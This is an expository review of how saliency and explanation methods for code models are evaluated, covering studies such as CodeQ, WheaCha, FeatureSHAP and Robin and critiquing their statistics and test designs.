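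Treating syntax tree nodes as single players means a separate calculation for each level of the tree, so the values of a node's children may not add up to the value of the node. The Owen value, from game theory, fixes this by first dividing the output among the groups and then dividing each group's share among its members. With the first rule in the table, *c* would get 1/2, and *a* and *b* would get 1/4 each.

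### Counting what a model relies on

While the scores so far describe one program, *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* (Khati, Velasco and colleagues, 2026) aims to describe a model's general behavior. Its method, CodeQ, measures the influence of earlier tokens on a prediction instead of the model's confidence in it. For each token the model generates, CodeQ finds a greedy rationale, a small set of earlier tokens that is enough to predict it. It then sorts the tokens in the rationale into categories, such as loops, punctuation or nouns, and combines the results over many programs.

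Khati and colleagues first fine-tuned two small models on text with gaps. They then used codeparrot-small (110 million parameters) to complete Python functions and BART-large (400 million) to write tests for Java methods. The Python experiment had four sets of 100 prompts, with 30 outputs for each prompt.

They conclude that the Python model relies on shallow cues such as indentation and punctuation much more than on program logic. The table shows eight of their 30 categories, for prompts that contained a signature and part of a function's body. The count is the average number of times that tokens in the category appeared in rationales, and the last column is the median probability that goes with them:

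| Category | Count | Median probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors | 180,000 | 0.063 |
| Expressions | 117,000 | 0.060 |
| Identifiers | 69,300 | 0.065 |
| Structural | 69,100 | 0.064 |
| Punctuation | 36,600 | 0.058 |
| Conditionals | 328 | 0.070 |
| Loops | 261 | 0.092 |
| Exceptions | 43 | 0.187 |

Indentation is not a separate category among the 30, and punctuation ranks only sixth. The largest category, errors, presumably contains code that the parser could not handle because the prompts stop partway through a function.

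The main problem is that the counts take no account of how common each category is. `count_even` has five punctuation marks and one `if`, so a method that picked tokens at random would choose punctuation five times as often as `if`. A fairer measure would be

preference = (category's share of the rationales) / (category's share of the prompts)

A value of 1 would mean that the model uses the category exactly as often as expected by chance. The raw counts can't show whether the model gives punctuation more weight than loops or the code just contains more punctuation.

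Unlike the counts, the median probabilities are higher for exceptions, loops and conditionals than for punctuation. This isn't strong evidence that the model relies on logic, because each probability seems to be that of the predicted token after the rationale token is added, so it also depends on the tokens CodeQ chose earlier. Also, 43 uses of exception-related tokens are very few for a reliable median.

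In the Java experiment too, counting rationale tokens ranks the parts of the input differently from averaging their influence. The method under test had an average influence of 0.5 on the generated tests. The class's fields had the lowest average, 0.006, but contributed the most rationale tokens, about 11,000.

### Does grouping reveal a signal?

Khati and colleagues give two reasons to think that their categories reveal real patterns in noisy data. The first is that the typical median probability rises about sixfold, from below 0.012 for the finest units to between 0.06 and 0.07 for the categories. Pooling alone can't cause that rise, because the median of pooled numbers always lies between the lowest and highest medians of the original groups. More likely, the two medians were calculated differently, for example by counting zeros in only one of them.

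The second reason is that entropy falls by about half. Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is, in bits:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of each kind of outcome. The reported entropy drops from 18.2–20.9 bits for tokens to 9.7–10.0 bits for categories, and Khati and colleagues take this drop as evidence that the categories are meaningful.

But merging outcomes never raises entropy, even when the groups are arbitrary. Suppose four tokens each make up a quarter of the rationales, which gives an entropy of 2 bits. Pairing `for` with `while` and `(` with `)` lowers it to 1 bit. Pairing `for` with `(` and `while` with `)` lowers it just as much, although that grouping makes no sense. Merging all four tokens lowers it to zero.

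A fair test would therefore compare the real categories with random groupings of the same sizes. Even then, lower entropy would only show that some categories are more common than others. A more informative test would measure how well a generated token's category predicts the categories in its rationale, and whether random groupings do equally well.

The reported entropy values are also puzzling. The entropy of 30 categories can't exceed log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits. Counting pairs of categories, one for the rationale and one for the generated token, raises the limit to 9.8 bits, but three of the four reported values are higher than that, so the calculation must have used some other set of outcomes.

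### Comparing the scores with people's reasons

In a separate study, Khati and colleagues showed 37 students and researchers ten outputs from the two models and asked which input tokens were responsible for them. They compared the answers with CodeQ's rationales using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either. For example, two sets of five tokens with one in common would score 1/9, or 0.11. The averages were 0.074 for completing Python code and 0.306 for writing Java tests.

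Khati and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning differs from that of human developers. The overlap is low, but the study doesn't compare it with the overlap expected by chance. Random choices overlap more when there are fewer tokens to choose from, so even the gap between the two tasks is hard to interpret. Eight of the ten outputs were also wrong, so for those the participants had to guess why a model had made a mistake, which is different from explaining how they would write the code themselves. When they saw CodeQ's explanations, 53.6% agreed with those for Python and 62% with those for Java.

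Li, McMillan and colleagues (2024), in *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?*, used people's eye movements instead of their opinions. An eye tracker recorded where 27 programmers looked while they read and summarised Java methods, 68 in all. The researchers then had language models summarise the same methods, in six set-ups that included GPT-4, StarCoder and Code Llama. They scored the input with SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by masking tokens. The calculation had four steps:

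1. For each input subtoken, add up the absolute values of its scores for all the words in the summary.
2. Average these totals over the subtokens of each token in the syntax tree, leaving out brackets and semicolons.
3. Compare the ranking of the tokens with their ranking by how long, or how often, programmers looked at them.
4. Add up the token scores in 18 categories, such as method calls and literals, and compare those too.

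Li and colleagues found no general relationship between the models' scores and the programmers' gaze. For any pairing of a model with an eye-tracking measure, the correlation was statistically significant for at most 22% of the methods. Most of those significant correlations were close to 0.5 or −0.5. Chance alone would make about 5% of the results significant, so there may be a real relationship in some methods, but its direction varies. Any two models, by contrast, agreed significantly on 85% of the methods. Models whose scores were closer to the programmers' gaze did not write better summaries.

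The second step, averaging, may have contributed to the mismatch. Shapley values are meant to be added, and averaging them lowers the score of a long name relative to a short one. If a method name consists of four subtokens with a score of 0.2 each, it gets 0.2 instead of 0.8. Programmers, however, probably take longer to read longer names. Averaging would therefore make models seem to rely less on method calls than programmers do, which is one of the differences that Li and colleagues found. They report similar results with and without absolute values, but testing this explanation would require comparing averages with sums.

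Eye movements are also an imperfect standard. Li and colleagues treat long and frequent fixations as a sign of mental effort, and a programmer may look longest at the code that is hardest to read, even if a comment or a `return` statement determines the content of the summary.

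## Whether saliency scores match the effects of edits

A saliency score is supposed to describe the model, so programmers' opinions and eye movements are doubtful standards for judging it. A more direct check is to edit the high-scoring parts of a program and see whether the model's output changes more than it does after similar edits elsewhere.

### Comparing two rankings

The rank-agreement test has four steps:

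1. Score every variable or statement in a program with the saliency method.
2. Make a semantics-preserving edit to each one separately, such as a neutral renaming, and measure its effect E over several random versions.
3. Rank the parts by score and again by effect.
4. Calculate how well the two rankings agree, and repeat this for many programs.

A common measure for the last step is Spearman's rank correlation. For *k* parts, with *d* as the difference between a part's two ranks,

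ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*² / (*k*(*k*² − 1))

The result is 1 if the rankings are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Here are invented numbers for a model that summarises `count_even`:

| Name | Saliency (rank) | Effect of renaming (rank) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `count_even` | 0.50 (1) | 0.90 (1) |
| `n` | 0.30 (2) | 0.02 (4) |
| `total` | 0.15 (3) | 0.20 (2) |
| `nums` | 0.05 (4) | 0.10 (3) |

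The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ is 0.4. A single function is weak evidence, because four names have only 24 possible orders and a random order would match perfectly one time in 24.

The largest mismatch is `n`, which has a high score although renaming it has little effect. The score may be wrong, or the model may rely on `n` because the function tests `n % 2 == 0`. In that case, renaming `n` everywhere leaves the test intact, so the summary should stay the same. A semantics-changing edit, such as replacing `== 0` with `== 1`, can help distinguish these explanations. If the summary changes from even to odd numbers, the score probably reflected what `n` does in the function. If the summary stays the same after both edits, the score is harder to defend.

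A low score combined with a large effect is also ambiguous. The method may have missed something important, or the model may have reacted to an odd placeholder. The test also measures agreement, in Madsen and colleagues' sense, for only one kind of edit, and a method can predict the effects of deletion well but those of renaming badly.

Rabin and colleagues came close to this test when they renamed the key variables from their reduced programs, but they compared two groups of variables rather than two rankings. Most other studies have compared scores with the effects of deletion.

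### Attention and deleted statements

In *AutoFocus*, Bui, Yu and Jiang (2019) ran an early version of the test on attention weights. They trained a graph network to recognise which of ten sorting algorithms a Java program used. They kept 200 of their 1,023 GitHub programs for testing, and the network classified 85% of these correctly.

The network gives each node of the syntax tree an attention weight. Bui and colleagues scored each statement by adding up the weights under it. They then deleted statements, along with everything nested inside them, and recorded how the probability of the correct algorithm changed. Within a program, the correlation between scores and changes averaged 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.26. They concluded that attention can be used to interpret the network's decisions.

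Statement size could explain part of this correlation. A loop that contains most of the sorting code has many nodes, so its weights add up to a large score, and deleting it removes most of the program. The score and the effect of deletion would then rise together even if the network spread its attention evenly. Comparing the scores with the number of nodes in each statement would show how much attention adds beyond size.

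Bui and colleagues define the change as the probability after the deletion minus the probability before it, so it is negative for an important statement. Under this definition, a positive correlation would mean that the network attends most to statements that make the right answer less likely. They presumably reversed the sign or used absolute values.

### Separating decisive features from the rest

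A ranking doesn't show where the important parts end. *WheaCha*, a method presented at the OOPSLA conference in 2023, draws a line between "wheat", the features that decide a prediction, and "chaff", everything else. The wheat is the shortest part of a program that meets two conditions:

- **Sufficient:** the model makes the same prediction from the wheat alone.
- **Necessary:** the prediction changes when the wheat is removed.

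In the paper's example, a model correctly names a Java method `addItem`. The line `log("Add item;");` is enough to produce that name by itself, but deleting it from the full method barely changes the probabilities. The fragment `mItems.add();` is also enough by itself, and deleting it does noticeably change the probabilities. SIVAND requires only that a fragment be enough by itself, so it could have stopped at the logging line. The paper reports that removing SIVAND's fragments from full programs hardly ever changes the prediction.

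The search for wheat has two stages. The first tries single statements, then pairs, then groups of three. In over a million programs, no larger group was needed. The second stage shortens those statements by deleting pieces or replacing names with words that the model has never seen. Replacement helps because a prediction can depend on a construct but not on a particular name. If `foo.bar` still qualifies as wheat after `bar` becomes an unknown word, but `foo` alone doesn't, the model was using the fact that the code accesses a field.

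The researchers applied the method to four models. code2vec and seq-GNN name methods, GGNN finds misused variables, and CodeBERT writes documentation. The wheat averaged 6 to 10 tokens and never exceeded 15. The table shows what it consisted of, in percent of programs, with ranges where the researchers used several datasets:

| Model | Only single identifiers | At least one expression | Data-flow or similar links needed |
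| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| code2vec | 50–59 | 41–50 | not applicable |
| seq-GNN | 64–78 | 22–33 | 1–3 |
| GGNN | 53 | 46 | under 1 |
| CodeBERT | 49 | 51 | not applicable |

The paper concludes that the decisive features are mainly lexical. Its own categories clearly support this only for seq-GNN, and for CodeBERT the split is even. But an expression such as `mItems.add()` also contains names, so the first column probably understates how much the models rely on names. More strikingly, the last column shows that seq-GNN and GGNN hardly ever need the links they receive between related uses of a variable.

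### How other methods compare with the wheat

The researchers then checked whether common saliency methods give high scores to the wheat. They used 79,208 programs for which an exhaustive search had found no shorter wheat. The table gives the percentage of programs whose entire wheat was among the highest-scoring features, as a range over the four models:

| Method | Top 10% of features | Top 50% | Top 90% |
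| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 2–8 | 9–14 | 23–30 |
| SHAP | 4–6 | 6–16 | 55–74 |
| Attention | 38–53 | 51–63 | 60–69 |

This criterion is strict, since missing one token out of eight counts as a failure. A random choice of half the tokens would include all eight 0.4% of the time, so all three methods do better than chance in the middle column. A random 90% would include all eight about 43% of the time. Integrated gradients does worse than chance here, which suggests that it often puts at least one wheat token near the bottom of its ranking.

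The 2023 version adds that SIVAND and the counterfactual explanations of Cito and colleagues don't capture the wheat precisely either. It reports that people identified faulty models much more accurately with WheaCha's explanations than with any of these alternatives.

All of these comparisons treat the wheat as the right answer. *WheaCha* defines wheat by what happens after large deletions, while a gradient describes very small changes to the input, so a mismatch doesn't show which is wrong. The paper says the poor results were to be expected because the criteria differ.

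To check that the wheat was not just a reaction to broken code, the researchers retrained the models on similar fragments. They recruited 458 students and 84 developers to judge whether each fragment fitted the label of the program it came from. After retraining, the wheat stayed the same for 93% to 97% of programs, while SIVAND's fragments stayed the same for only 38% to 46%. The retraining may have contributed to this large difference, because many of the added fragments had the original program's label, which would teach a model to keep using them.

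### Scoring whole statements

*FeatureSHAP*, the method of Vitale and colleagues, gives Shapley values to whole statements. It works in three steps:

1. **Split.** A parser called Tree-sitter divides a function into its declaration and its top-level statements, which makes four parts for `count_even`.
2. **Remove.** The method deletes different combinations of parts and runs the model on what remains.
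3. **Compare.** It measures how similar each new output is to the original one, from 0 to 1. For summaries it uses BERTScore, which compares meanings, and for generated code it uses CodeBLEU, which compares wording, syntax and data flow.

FeatureSHAP then calculates the Shapley values from these similarities. If the input is an English request for code, a language model rather than the parser splits it.

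An input of 200 tokens has 2²⁰⁰ combinations, but dividing it into eight parts leaves only 2⁸, or 256. The similarity measures need only the model's output, so the method also works on commercial models whose internal probabilities are hidden.

The main experiment checked whether irrelevant text gets a low score. The researchers inserted one extra part into each input and kept the case only if the output stayed exactly the same. In one version the insertion was a nonsensical sentence, for instance about zebras finding their way through caves by sonar. In the other it was a part taken from another input in the same benchmark. They tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, from 3 to 32 billion parameters, and GPT-4.1-nano. All the scores in an input add up to 1, and the table shows the average share that went to the insertion, as a range over the four models:

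| Task and insertion | FeatureSHAP | TokenSHAP | Language model's guess | Random scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing code, nonsense | 0.010–0.029 | 0.044–0.102 | not tested | 0.161–0.180 |
| Writing code, borrowed part | 0.009–0.025 | 0.067–0.107 | 0.014–0.028 | 0.146–0.170 |
| Summarising, nonsense | 0.017–0.049 | 0.041–0.097 | not tested | 0.173–0.194 |
| Summarising, borrowed part | 0.017–0.035 | 0.049–0.123 | 0.022–0.031 | 0.163–0.190 |

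TokenSHAP estimates a Shapley value for each token, and the researchers added these values up. This comparison appears in the 2026 journal version but not in the first version, which Vitale and colleagues released in December 2025. FeatureSHAP's median was zero for every model and every row, so it usually gave the insertion no credit.

### Why the noise test is easy to pass

The filter nearly guarantees this result. Removing the insertion from the full input restores the original input, and the filter kept only cases in which both gave the same output, so the insertion must score zero in that comparison. It can get a nonzero score only from comparisons in which other parts are missing too. Vitale and colleagues also say that they used only "essential" combinations to save time, although elsewhere they describe the scores as exact. If the essential combinations are those with one part left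 out, as seems likely, a different result was almost impossible.

TokenSHAP doesn't have this advantage. It removes single words from the inserted sentence, which leaves mangled sentences that the filter never checked.

The best reason to doubt the test is that a method can pass it without measuring how the model under study behaves. GPT-5-mini assigned scores by reading each input and output, without running that model on altered inputs. Its average score for the insertion was still lower than FeatureSHAP's in three of the eight comparisons. The researchers point out that GPT-5-mini can recognise an insertion because the text is out of place.

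The filter also discarded most of the data, leaving 5% to 35% of the inputs depending on the model and the task. It removed every input where the model did respond to the insertion, and those are the inputs where a good method should give a high score.

Removing parts of a program can also break it. `count_even` has 16 combinations of parts, but only four are functions that run without an error on `[3, 4, 8]`, and only the complete one returns 2. Without `total = 0`, for example, `total` is undefined, so the assignment may get credit only because removing it breaks the code. Vitale and colleagues accept that some shortened inputs may be unlike the training data, but say this is inherent in such methods.

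They also asked 37 people, mostly students, to rate six explanations. The median rating was 4 out of 5, both for usefulness and for whether the scores reflected what had influenced the output. The participants could judge whether an explanation looked sensible, but they could not check what the model had used.

### Dead code as a harder test

Inserting dead code would make a better test, because the program still works. Suppose a researcher adds `label = "odd"` to `count_even`. The line doesn't change what the function returns, but it might mislead a model into writing "counts odd numbers", in which case the line's saliency score should be high.

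The researcher would therefore keep every case and check whether the scores are high where the output changed and low where it didn't. To measure the model's response, the researcher could replace the line with another dead line, such as `label = "x"`. Deleting the line instead would make the test partly circular for FeatureSHAP, which calculates its scores from deletions.

The test needs enough cases of both kinds, so it should use a model that is sometimes distracted by dead code, as GPT-3.5 was in Shen and colleagues' experiments.

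### Explanations before and after an edit

Another approach is to edit the program and see whether the explanation changes. *Robin* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a C program that compares two strings. Renaming its variables did not change the category the classifier assigned. An explanation method based on changing the input picked five important features before the renaming and five after, but only one feature appeared in both sets.

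They repeated this with several kinds of semantics-preserving edit, using only edited programs for which the prediction had stayed the same. One classifier identified the author of a C++ program, and the other identified the problem that a C program solves. The table shows the average Jaccard similarity between the ten most important features before and after:

| Method | Author | Problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
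| Random choice | 0.012 | 0.035 |
| LEMNA | 0.016 | 0.048 |
| LIME | 0.059 | 0.096 |
| Zou and colleagues' method | 0.368 | 0.385 |
| Robin | 0.928 | 0.527 |

LIME fits a linear model to the outputs of the model being explained on many altered versions of an input, and LEMNA is a similar method for more complicated models. Both can give different answers when run twice on the same program, so the edits are not the only cause of their low values. Robin trains a single network to pick the features for every program, and penalises it for picking different ones after an edit.

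A stable explanation isn't necessarily correct. If the classifier relied on a name and gives the same answer after an edit removes it, the classifier must now be relying on something else, and an accurate explanation should change. A method that always picked the same features would get a perfect stability score.

Li and colleagues also measured how often the classifier made the same prediction when it received only the ten chosen features. For authorship, the rate was 14% with Robin's features and 33% with those of Zou and colleagues, so Robin's explanations were more stable but less faithful by this measure. Robin did much better, at 93% against 70%, when a network trained on the chosen features replaced the classifier, but the explanations are supposed to be about the original classifier.

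Explanations of vulnerability detectors have similar problems. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Interpreters for GNN-Based Vulnerability Detection* that methods for explaining graph networks were neither effective nor stable. The detectors may be partly at fault, since *Coca* (2024) argues that an explanation of a fragile detector can only reveal the false patterns it has learned. Imgrund, Ganz and colleagues (2023) found that explanations of transformer-based detectors point to irrelevant code. If a detector does rely on that code, the explanation is right and the detector needs fixing.

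### Compiled code

Some models take machine instructions as input instead of source code. They turn each function into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar functions can be found by comparing embeddings. *Which Instructions Matter the Most*, by Dannehl, Valenzuela and Kinder, studied two such models, CLAP and jTrans, by masking one instruction at a time and measuring how far the embedding moved. Both models had been trained to fill in masked tokens, so masking an instruction produced inputs more like those seen in training than deleting it would have.

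Calls to other functions were among the most important instructions. In a function of seven instructions, masking the call to `free` reduced the similarity to the original embedding to 0.498, while masking any other instruction left it at 0.932 or higher. For CLAP, calls mattered most when the input included the name of the library function. Calls to unnamed functions were about as important as the average instruction, so CLAP evidently uses names even though few of them survive in compiled code.

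The instruction `endbr64` shows why a high score for irrelevant code can be correct. It is a security measure that marks where a jump is allowed to land, and it does nothing else. jTrans gave it more weight than the average instruction. Dannehl and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing `endbr64` made jTrans significantly more accurate. Removing it changed the model's output without changing the functions' results, which is consistent with its high score.

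In *Fool Me If You Can*, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied how scores change after an edit. They attacked BinShot, a model that decides whether two compiled functions are similar. They copied instructions from one function into another, behind a jump that skips them, until BinShot wrongly judged the two functions similar. With up to 100 extra instructions, this worked in at least 98.9% of cases for each of ten functions.

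Uhm and colleagues then compared scores for 1,000 functions before and after the insertion. SHAP values were widely spread before it and clustered near zero after it, and gradient scores fell. In one example, four instructions switched from counting against similarity to counting towards it. They conclude that the insertion distracts the model from the important instructions.

A simpler explanation for the shift in SHAP values is that their sum depends on the model's output, so they have to change when the output does. Uhm and colleagues suggest that the values cluster near zero because their search stops as soon as BinShot's prediction changes. They also note that explanation methods can give contradictory results, and they didn't check which one was more accurate here.

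The rank-agreement test would suit compiled code, because many instructions have close equivalents. For example, `mov rax, 0` and `xor rax, rax` both set a register to zero, but the second also changes some status flags, so a tool has to check that no later instruction reads the changed flags. A researcher could score the instructions in a function, replace each with an equivalent, and see whether replacing the highest-scoring instructions moves the embedding furthest.
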